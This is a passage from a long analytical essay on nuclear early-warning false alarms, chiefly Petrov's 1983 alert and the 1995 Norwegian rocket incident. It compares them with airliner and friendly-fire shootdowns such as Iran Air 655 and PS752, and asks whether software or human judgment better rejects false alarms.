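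More specifically, this experience made him doubt the alert because it looked too good. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that he was not sure one could pass them all under those circumstances. Chatham House cites a later observation that the system technically could not give its highest reliability rating in such conditions. An officer who knew only the operating instructions would probably have taken that rating as a reason to believe the alarm.

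Engineers could have programmed some of Petrov's reasons for doubt into the system. A program can reject a rating that should be impossible in the current lighting, as long as an engineer has noticed the problem and written the test. It can also discount a sensor with a known record of false alarms, although a system less than a year into full service has a short record. But engineers can't write a specific test for a flaw they haven't found. The signal presumably passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks because none of them tested for sunlight reflecting off clouds.

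General distrust of the equipment is as much a reason to dismiss a real warning as a false one. Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds at 50–50 and said he had never been absolutely certain that the alarm was false. If that was also his estimate at the time, his report of a false alarm was more confident than his evidence justified. His superiors would not have learned how uncertain he was, whereas a program that reported a probability would have given them that information.

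### The third reason: no other source confirmed it

Petrov told The Washington Post that the ground radars had shown no evidence of an attack. Forden and colleagues estimated that the radars could give up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites about 30, so a missile would have appeared on radar roughly 15 minutes after launch. Petrov decided within five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. The lack of a radar detection was therefore almost no evidence against an attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

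The visual picture was better evidence if the operators had a clear view, because a launch should have been visible within the first few minutes. But the picture also came from the satellites, so it was not fully independent of the alarm.

Corroboration is the easiest of Petrov's reasons to turn into code, because dual phenomenology, which requires confirmation from two independent types of sensor, is already a fixed rule. Software would probably have applied it more accurately than he did. A program can calculate when each radar should first detect a missile and mark the alarm as unconfirmed until then, so it would not treat the lack of a detection before that time as evidence of a false alarm. The Soviet protocol did not require Petrov to wait for a second source, and by his account he was supposed to go by the computer.

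### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular version of the story, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The BBC writes that Soviet protocol was to retaliate and that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Petrov thought it mattered who was on duty. He said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, that the others had learned to give and obey orders, and that one of them would have raised the alarm. Blair, a specialist on nuclear command who had met Petrov, supported this part of the story. Chatham House quotes him as saying that Petrov "had not been trained and conditioned to respond to warnings by checking boxes".

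Podvig responded to the popular version in a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. He sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account and thinks Petrov deserves the praise, especially since the system's designers took pride in having computers rather than people make the assessment. But he does not think Petrov averted a war. The computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the most drastic result would have been the preliminary command. Soviet forces would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing.

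The disagreement is mostly about whether the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. Podvig argues that it could not have, because its geography left too little time. Two earlier alarms support his view of the chain from warning to launch. In 1978 the early-warning army cancelled an alarm caused by training data, and in March 1979 the system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as a real one. Podvig notes that neither event activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a history of the Russian warning satellites, also thinks officers higher up could well have called off the 1983 alarm when the radars did not confirm it.

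Podvig's point about waiting for explosions is his strongest, because it holds even if every officer in the chain had believed the alarm. His claim that someone above Petrov would have recognised the error is weaker, and he called it certain in 2022 but only likely in 2025. The higher posts may also have relied on Petrov for some of their information, since his later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him with questions. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have had to wait perhaps ten minutes before radar data could show that he was wrong. The leadership might have issued the preliminary command in that time, and Chatham House also treats this as the step that his report helped to avoid. Petrov seems to deserve credit for ending a dangerous alarm early, but nuclear war would have been unlikely even if he had confirmed the attack.

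It is also hard to know whether another officer would have done the same. All but one of the Soviet command centres that received the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s recognised it as a mistake, so scepticism was not limited to engineers. But the one that obeyed made the kind of error Petrov feared his colleagues would make.

Much of the story depends on Petrov's memory. Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear incidents as virtually nonexistent. The public learned of this one only in the 1990s, after Yuri Votintsev, the retired commander of the missile-defence forces, disclosed it. A semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983, possibly by mistake. Petrov took no notes during the alarm, and when investigators asked why, he said he did not have a third hand. It is still unknown how the General Staff interpreted the alarm, whether anyone told the Soviet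 leader, Yuri Andropov, or what either would have done if Petrov had confirmed it.

### The repair

Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat. He told the BBC that he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. The defence minister had what one account calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Programmers rewrote the software that was supposed to filter out reflections.

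The Soviet Union also added a second viewing angle. Podvig's list of launches shows that an early-warning satellite, Cosmos 1546, went into geostationary orbit on 29 March 1984, where it stayed above the same point on the equator, over the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues infer that it served as a backup to the Oko satellites in their elliptical orbits, since a reflection would not reach both at once. This is plausible, but the plan may predate the false alarm, because the launch came only six months later and the Soviet Union had tried a geostationary warning satellite as early as 1975.

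The second satellite could corroborate an alarm in the first few minutes, when the radars could not. This was not dual phenomenology, because both satellites detected infrared light. Anything that looked like a rocket plume from every direction could still trigger a false alarm from both, and so could an error in any software they shared.

Later satellites could look down at the earth as well as across its edge. The Soviet Union launched the first of these in February 1991, and Russia began launching their successors, the EKS satellites, in 2015. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning* page lists four EKS satellites as possibly operational in January 2026. Serpukhov-15 still receives the data, as does a second centre in the Russian Far East.

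## Why did a research rocket alarm Russia in 1995?

On the morning of 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off the north-west coast of Norway. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the warning system apparently identified it as a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Unlike the missiles on the screens in November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, this rocket was real, so the Russians had to work out what kind of rocket it was.

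NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)* explains that the scientists wanted to study a fountain of charged particles that rises thousands of miles from the upper atmosphere. Their instruments flew north over Svalbard, climbed to nearly 1,500 kilometres and came down on the polar ice cap. The scientists needed a four-stage Black Brant XII to reach that height, a much bigger rocket than any launched from Andøya before.

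### How the rocket resembled a Trident

The radar stood near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula in north-western Russia. Radar signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a distant rocket until it climbs above the radar's horizon. Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the radar would have detected:

1. The first and second stages burned out and fell away at low altitude. They never rose above the horizon, so the radar did not detect them.
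2. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but it was moving fast enough to coast above it. The radar then detected an empty stage trailing the rocket, at about the speed and distance at which a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile.
3. The fourth stage climbed into view under power. Its speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident flying on its second stage, and it burned out at about the same height.
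4. The Black Brant ejected its nosecone at an altitude and speed similar to those at which a Trident ejects its own.

The radar's resolution was too low to show that the rocket was not a Trident. Forden and colleagues call the coincidences uncanny, and think it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to sound an alarm when these signs appeared. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers did classify the rocket as a combat missile (collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia*, 2020). If they did, the software correctly applied a test that could not distinguish a Trident from a large research rocket.

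The four resemblances were weaker evidence of a Trident than they seemed, because they were not independent. Two rockets that climb at similar speeds tend to drop their stages and nosecones at similar points. All the evidence also came from a single radar.

### Why a single missile seemed plausible

The rocket alarmed Russia because its planners feared an attack that would begin with a single missile. Petrov had doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. By that reasoning, a single missile should have been even harder to believe, especially one heading away from Russia.

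Forden and colleagues write that the rocket flew across the path that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile with several warheads could have set off a pattern of nuclear explosions there, high enough to blind the Russian radars. The radars then could not have measured the size of an attack by land-based missiles or by submarines in the North Atlantic. According to a 2018 Russian newspaper article, also in the Russia Matters collection, the Russian military was studying this possibility at the time.

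Chatham House adds that the Russians also considered the possibility of an attack on the Kola peninsula, where they kept nuclear submarines. An American submarine had collided with a Russian missile submarine in the Arctic in 1993, which may have made the radar operators more likely to see a threat.

A rule requiring a minimum number of missiles would have rejected the 1983 alarm, but it could not have safely rejected this one, because a single missile could have been a blinding attack. To catch such an attack, engineers would have had to let one missile trigger an alarm, which would also have allowed a provocateur with only one rocket to trigger it.

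### What probably ended the alarm

The Russian government has never released official details about the incident. Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, reports that the Russian military insisted its system had worked properly and stopped the alarm at the right time. Explanations of how the system stopped the alarm rely on physics, press reports and interviews.

The most important evidence probably came from Russia's satellites, which showed no launch from the American missile fields. Russia had a full set of nine Oko satellites in January 1995, and Chatham House names two of them, Cosmos 2217 and Cosmos 2261, as covering those fields when the research rocket was launched. Forden and colleagues point out that the satellites would have revealed a Minuteman launch within minutes, long before the radars could.

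This also made the blinding attack implausible. Blinding the radars would have made little sense unless a large attack was under way or about to begin, and high-altitude explosions over the Arctic would have warned Russia that something was coming. Forden and colleagues conclude that Russian leaders must have decided the rocket was probably not the start of a coordinated attack.

The satellites could not rule out a submarine attack, however, because they did not watch the oceans. Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert. An officer at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that no extraordinary action was needed because the trajectory pointed towards Spitsbergen, in Svalbard. That would be good evidence against a warhead aimed at Moscow,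 but weaker evidence against a missile meant to explode high over the Arctic.

Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999) gives a different ending, in which the matter was resolved only when the rocket splashed down near Spitsbergen. This is less convincing because NASA places the impact on the polar ice cap, and the rocket would have needed many more minutes to fall from its highest point. The countdown for a similar 1999 flight in Deehr's *A Co-Investigator Project for the Cornell University Cleft Accelerated Plasma Experimental Rocket* allows about 12 minutes from launch to the highest point. Ten minutes of tracking fits that well, since the radar would have missed the start of the flight.

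### The lost notification

Norway had told Russia about the launch five weeks in advance. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) published the full text of the letter, which the Norwegian foreign ministry sent to the foreign embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said no reply was necessary. Norway therefore had no way of knowing whether the letter had reached any radar operators.

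The letter announced three rockets, a four-stage Black Brant XII and two small meteorological ones. The launch window ran from five in the morning to noon every day from 15 January to 10 February, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions in the upper atmosphere. Most of the letter listed the areas where ships should watch for falling stages. It did not include the Black Brant's planned altitude or any warning that it was larger than earlier rockets. Someone who knew about rockets could have worked this out from the number of stages, or from the predicted impact point of the last one, about 1,800 kilometres north of the launch site.

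It is unclear what happened to the message. Chatham House cites one claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff, and another, from an American senator, that it got lost in the mail. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, most likely never received it. But in 2005 he also suggested that it might have arrived without anyone noticing that this rocket was bigger than usual. Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, and the operators may have expected another of the same kind.

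These two explanations call for different remedies. If the letter got lost, a direct line to the warning centre would have solved the problem. If the operators had the letter but did not expect a large rocket, the letter also needed to describe what the radar would detect.

The United States and Russia had a direct channel for notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, but the agreement did not cover scientific rockets. Chatham House notes that Norway and Russia had no such channel and still have none. Norway changed its notification procedures after 1995, according to Podvig.

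### The launch of January 1999

According to Deehr, the scientists launched a follow-up experiment from Andøya on 21 January 1999, and it reached 1,360 kilometres. NASA had announced that the experiment would use the same type of rocket as in 1995. That week, the Jamestown Foundation reported that a spokesman for Russia's Strategic Missile Force had said its sensors detected a Norwegian research rocket and confirmed that its path posed no threat. This was almost certainly the same launch.

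Norway had notified Russia this time too. The Jamestown Foundation inferred that communication between the Russian foreign and defence ministries had improved, and that the warning computers had become better at distinguishing friend from foe. The inference about communication is reasonable, but the one about the computers has little support, because officers who expected the rocket could have identified it with the old software.

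Better sensors are also an unlikely explanation. Russia's satellites had deteriorated since 1995, and in 1998 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that they could work for no more than 17 hours a day. The notification probably made the difference, but after the publicity of 1995, Russian officers also had good reason to watch for large rockets from Andøya. The spokesman's statement does not make clear whether the computers sounded an alarm that people then cancelled, as they apparently had four years before.

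### How dangerous was it?

The day after the 1995 launch, President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. The suitcase, called the Cheget, is a terminal that lets the president confer with military leaders and authorise the preliminary command, the step before a launch order.

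Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, concluded in 1999 that the 1995 alarm was "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a threat that seemed real. In a 1998 Washington Post article reprinted in the Congressional Record, David Hoffman reported that the alarm raised the alert level throughout Russia's strategic forces. He also quoted Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry and saw no danger, "none at all".

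Other accounts fall in between. Sokov wrote that the system activated automatically up to Yeltsin's briefcase, but that the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the missile crews. In 1996 congressional testimony quoted by the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey described some sort of alert, but "not a full strategic alert".

Podvig doubts that the briefcase was used that day. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He rated the event's seriousness three out of ten. He also found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day, and in 2025 he added that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system had confirmed that the briefcase was used on 25 January. In 2004, however, he had written that the alarm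 seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command.

Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate the alarm. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested within two days that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. Izvestia later reported that the officers who ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and wanted to show how useful they were. Some of the news was also wrong. The Interfax agency reported that Russian defences had intercepted the rocket, although Russia had no missile defences in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. But Dvorkin, as a Defence Ministry official, had a reason to play the event down, so his denial is not strong evidence either.

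Whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase matters less than Pry assumes. Podvig points out, as he does about 1983, that standard procedure allowed the leaders to issue only the preliminary command until nuclear explosions confirmed an attack. No account suggests that they issued even that. On the available evidence, Russia was not close to launching its missiles that morning.

Theodore Postol, one of Forden's co-authors, makes a more persuasive case for concern in Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015). He argues that Russia might have launched its forces if the same alarm had come during a political crisis. Podvig's rating of three out of ten doesn't address this argument, because it applies to the alarm as it happened. Podvig's own 2004 memo partly supports Postol. He wrote that launch on warning would become Russia's main option only when it had additional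 information, as in a serious crisis when an attack seemed more likely. But his argument that there was too little time to launch on warning in 1983 counts against Postol's. How Russian leaders would act in a crisis remains uncertain.

### Judgment, sensors or politics?

Personal judgment has the least evidence behind it. No officer has described his reasoning in nearly as much detail as Petrov did. Somebody apparently overruled the computer's classification, but the only known grounds were the rocket's path and the lack of launches from American missile fields. Software could have checked both. People may still have been needed to see that a blinding attack made no sense without a larger one to follow it.

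The satellites gave better grounds for doubt, though only about land-based missiles. A strict rule of dual phenomenology would have rejected the alarm because only the radar had detected anything. But the rule would also have rejected a real Trident launch from the Norwegian Sea, which the radar would have tracked and the satellites would have missed.

Postol wants Russia to have access to satellite technology that can watch the oceans, which in 1995 would have shown at once that no submarine had launched a larger attack. Podvig opposed repairing the Russian warning system, arguing that new components would make it more complex and its operators more confident in it. He thought a malfunction might be more dangerous in the American system, because its operators had more reason to trust it. His objection applies to errors that Postol's proposed sensors might introduce.

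The calm political climate probably mattered most, because it made waiting acceptable. Forden and colleagues estimate that Trident missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected them. If the Russians tracked the rocket for ten minutes, they used all the time they would have had in a real attack. They could accept that risk if they thought an attack very unlikely, or if they were confident that enough of their forces would survive to retaliate.

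In 1995 the Russians had reason to think an attack unlikely. Chatham House notes that Russia and the United States had agreed a year earlier to stop targeting each other with their missiles. Good relations did not prevent the alarm, since the radar's computers presumably applied the same test in any political climate, but they gave people a reason to doubt it and would have made an explanation from Washington easier to believe. Podvig thinks a proposed centre for sharing warning data would probably have helped to identify the rocket, but he is not sure it would help in a serious crisis, when each side would have reasons to distrust the other's information.

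## When have people believed a false alarm?

The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 all ended without a launch, but four cases are too few to show how reliably people reject false alarms. If officers believed each false alarm with probability *f*, independently of the others, they would reject four in a row with probability (1 − *f*)⁴, which is 41% if *f* is 20% and 6% if *f* is 50%.

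There is also a selection effect, because if one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the others. Historians who can examine the record will therefore find mostly successes, whatever the value of *f*. Smaller failures could still have entered the record, as happened when a Soviet command centre obeyed a mistaken alert order. Adding the thousands of routine American conferences would enlarge the sample, but most of those concerned detections that nobody took for an attack.

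Mistakes in conventional air defence kill fewer people and usually lead to an inquiry. These cases are also a biased sample, because nobody investigates an aircraft that a crew correctly left alone. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show the conditions in which people have believed a false alarm.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the event from witness accounts and data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines radar, computers, displays and weapons.

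The Vincennes had begun firing at Iranian gunboats about four minutes before the Airbus took off. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the crew turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre. The Airbus was in the air for only seven minutes before the missiles hit it. What the crew reported in that time differed from what Aegis recorded:

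| | Aegis data | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well |
| Altitude | Steady climb, to 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Descent in the last minute, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the civil airway, about 3 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

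A transponder is a radio device that answers an interrogating signal with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship had intelligence linking the Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14 fighters. The identification supervisor saw this code on a separate read-out, which showed replies from the distance its operator had set. He had selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the read-out kept showing replies from near the airfield as the Airbus flew away. Military aircraft also used the airfield, and Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from one on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor had probably seen a real signal and attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Aegis, which matched each reply to a radar track,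 never assigned Mode II to the Airbus.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the Airbus was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed data over an internal voice circuit, then began reporting that the plane was descending. He repeated this whenever the line was free, and by the end he was shouting. His own console should have shown a steady climb.

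Two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The inquiry also considered the simpler explanation that he gave only the range and his listeners took it for the altitude, or that he confused the two numbers on his screen. The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining a mistake that everyone already knew about. But even if the coordinator misread a number, expectation may have mattered, because people who expected a dive had less reason to question a report of one.

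Memory is a further complication. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the Airbus was at that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without doing so. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. The captain therefore heard the same error from more than one person, but the adviser was only repeating what he had been told.

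The Aegis software had the right data in this case, but people misinterpreted it. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, however, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The equipment also made the errors easier to make, because an operator had to move the transponder setting by hand to follow a target, and the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crowe suggested that the screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

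### Expectation and doubt aboard the Vincennes

The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark, whose crew failed to recognize the attack in time. That failure led to revised rules stressing that captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an unusual assault over the Fourth of July weekend.

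Standing guidance in the American task force also called for ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This built a high prior probability of attack into the procedure, although Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled that Sunday. A crew member checked the timetable when the Airbus appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, later ordered the guidance corrected.

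The crew then treated missing evidence as a sign of an attack. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy during the climb to monitor the international distress frequency. The ship's other warnings went out on a military frequency, and several were addressed to an Iranian fighter. An airliner was quite likely to stay silent, so its silence was weak evidence of hostility. The ship also detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, which the captain, Will Rogers, knew was also consistent with an F-14 flying with its radar off.

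Some people had doubts. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because of the missing radar emissions. He fired at about 10 nautical miles, less than five minutes after learning of the possible threat.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian civilian flight and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, based on its path, its lack of radar emissions, F-14s' limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. So a human crew could reach the right conclusion from much the same signals. But this was easier for the Sides, which was not fighting gunboats and did not have the aircraft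 flying straight towards it.

The senior reviewers disagreed about whether the crew's errors changed the outcome. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crowe thought neither error was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft approaching during a battle would have remained "assumed hostile". Rogers's earlier decision to wait supports Crist and Fogarty, since it suggests that evidence could influence him. But if Crowe was right, the case for better data is weaker, because accurate altitudes would not have stopped the crew from treating the airliner as hostile.

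The errors also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft had been diving, traveling at more than 500 miles an hour, and flying outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed that all three statements were wrong.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack in bad weather and fired at radar contacts for hours. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a 2001 study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, that no attack had happened that night.

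Within hours, Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, told his superiors that freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonar operators could explain many of the reports, and he recommended a full evaluation before any further action. President Johnson still ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress soon authorised him to use force in South-East Asia.

Officials in Washington gave weight to intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack. Hanyok found that analysts had misread these messages, some of which probably concerned the battle of 2 August, and had left most of the contrary intercepts out of their reports. An apparently independent source had therefore also proved unreliable. Time pressure explains less here than in the Vincennes case, since the ships were no longer in danger when Washington decided to strike. Herrick reported his doubts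 up the chain of command, as Petrov did in 1983, but this did not stop the strike.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, reopened its inquiry after Russia released the flight recorders. It reported in 1993 that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. One had been flying near Kamchatka earlier that night. The commanders had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the airliner.

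The Soviet commanders who had Korean Air Lines Flight 007 shot down in 1983 believed they were dealing with a spy plane, not a nuclear attack, so this was a more limited false alarm. They were short of time because the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, although it had first entered more than an hour earlier. Nobody called it on the international distress frequency. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, later said he had seen two rows of windows but had not told his ground controllers, who did not ask. The airliner was off course because its crew had made a navigation error, and Soviet radars had correctly detected a real aircraft where it should not have been.

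### Ukraine International 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected the United States to strike back. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

The unit had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned its direction system. Iran's *Factual Report* gives the resulting error as 107 degrees. The operator saw a target at a bearing of 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west. Subtracting the error puts the aircraft at 143 degrees, to the south-east. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from the direction of Iraq, which fit the expected attack.

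The operator reported the target to his command as a threat. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that he received no reply and then fired, although Iranian procedure did not allow him to fire without orders. AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020) reports that the military's coordination centre had already cleared the flight to depart. Someone else in the system therefore had the information he needed.

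Iran's final report blamed the missile operator. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that he probably misidentified the aircraft, and found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval. But it calls Iran's explanation evasive, argues that the unit's misalignment alone should not have led to a shootdown, and criticises Iran for placing missile units on high alert beside an open international airport. The unit had been deployed for six hours, and four other airliners had taken off shortly before. If the operator or his commanders had compared those flights with the radar picture, they could have discovered that every direction was wrong. This supports Canada's view that others shared responsibility for the failure, although only Iran has access to all the evidence.

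### USS Gettysburg and the war with Iran

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports that the crew mistook both jets for cruise missiles. American ships were then fighting the Houthis in Yemen, who had been firing missiles and drones at them. According to The Washington Times (2025), the downed jet was returning to its aircraft carrier with others after a strike on Houthi targets. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that nobody died.

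The Navy's 152-page investigation found problems that had built up well before that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) lists rushed training and failed equipment among them, and the Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, cites a lack of integrated training. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the mistake coming too late to use it. The fighters had come from the carrier the Gettysburg was there to protect, so the information needed to identify them was nearby.

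Friendly fire brought down three more American aircraft in March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the F-15E fighters during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely. The statement confirms the mistake but does not give its cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment during its investigation. The fighting suggests that Kuwaiti forces strongly expected an attack, but neither account shows whether equipment or communications failed.

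The causes of the better-documented cases overlap, but not completely:

| Case | Crisis expectation | Time pressure | Missing communication | Equipment or its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonkin, 1964 | Real attack two days earlier | Little by the time of the air strikes | Contrary intercepts left out of reports | False radar and sonar contacts |
| KAL 007, 1983 | Spy plane nearby that night | Airliner about to leave Soviet airspace | No distress-frequency call; pilot did not report the windows | No Soviet radar fault known |
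| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Gun battle and warnings of attack | Less than five minutes | Radio warnings unanswered | Transponder read-out set to the wrong place |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Expected American counterstrike | Target seemed to be approaching Tehran | No reply from command | Direction error of over 100 degrees |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Ongoing war with the Houthis | Too late for a friendly-fire warning | Jets' identity did not reach the crew in time | Equipment failures |

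### Experiments on expectation and stress

Inquiries can show that people expected an attack, but not what they would have done otherwise. Experiments can test the effect of expectations, although the closest ones involve police officers rather than missile crews. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), Paul Taylor put 306 American officers through a simulated call and randomly varied what a dispatcher told them about a suspect. In some versions, the suspect quickly pulled out a mobile phone. In those versions, 62% of officers shot him when the dispatcher had said he seemed to be holding a gun, compared with 28% when the dispatcher had said nothing about an object and 6% when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone.

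The officers saw the same movement in each condition, so the difference came from what they had heard beforehand. They had good reason to consider the dispatcher's information, since a report of a gun usually makes a gun more likely. But one wrong report can outweigh what a person could see by looking carefully, as happened when the Vincennes crew heard "F-14".

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested stress separately in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* They had 36 police officers respond to suspects on video who either fired a gun or surrendered. In the high-anxiety condition, a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers. Officers in this condition were more likely to shoot suspects who were surrendering. Their eye movements did not appear to change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on expectation than on what was in front of them. This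 resembles the medical officers' account of the Vincennes, where the consoles showed the correct altitude.

People who expect few real targets make the opposite error and miss real ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Warning officers who see false alarms for years may therefore be good at rejecting them partly because they no longer expect a real attack.

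None of these experiments reproduces a command post, where several people have minutes to confer. They are good evidence that expectation and fear can change how people respond to the same signal, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a missile warning.

### How the nuclear alarms differed

In all five cases in the table, people had seen real hostile or suspicious activity nearby, usually within the previous few days. The officers in the nuclear cases had seen no such activity. Relations were very bad in 1983, but Soviet and American forces were not fighting each other, and Petrov still considered a surprise attack unlikely.

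The threshold for acting was also lower, because a captain who fires by mistake destroys one aircraft and does not start a nuclear war. Some of these people may have been no more convinced that the threat was real than an officer who would refuse to recommend a nuclear launch.

There were also usually fewer levels of command between the sensor and the decision to fire. The operator in Tehran was able to launch a missile without his command's approval, though he was not supposed to, and Rogers needed only brief agreement from a superior who could not check the ship's data himself. In the nuclear cases, a launch would have had to go through several levels of command and a number of reversible steps after the first alarm. But the Gulf of Tonkin shows that extra levels of command do not help much if senior leaders already believe the enemy is attacking.

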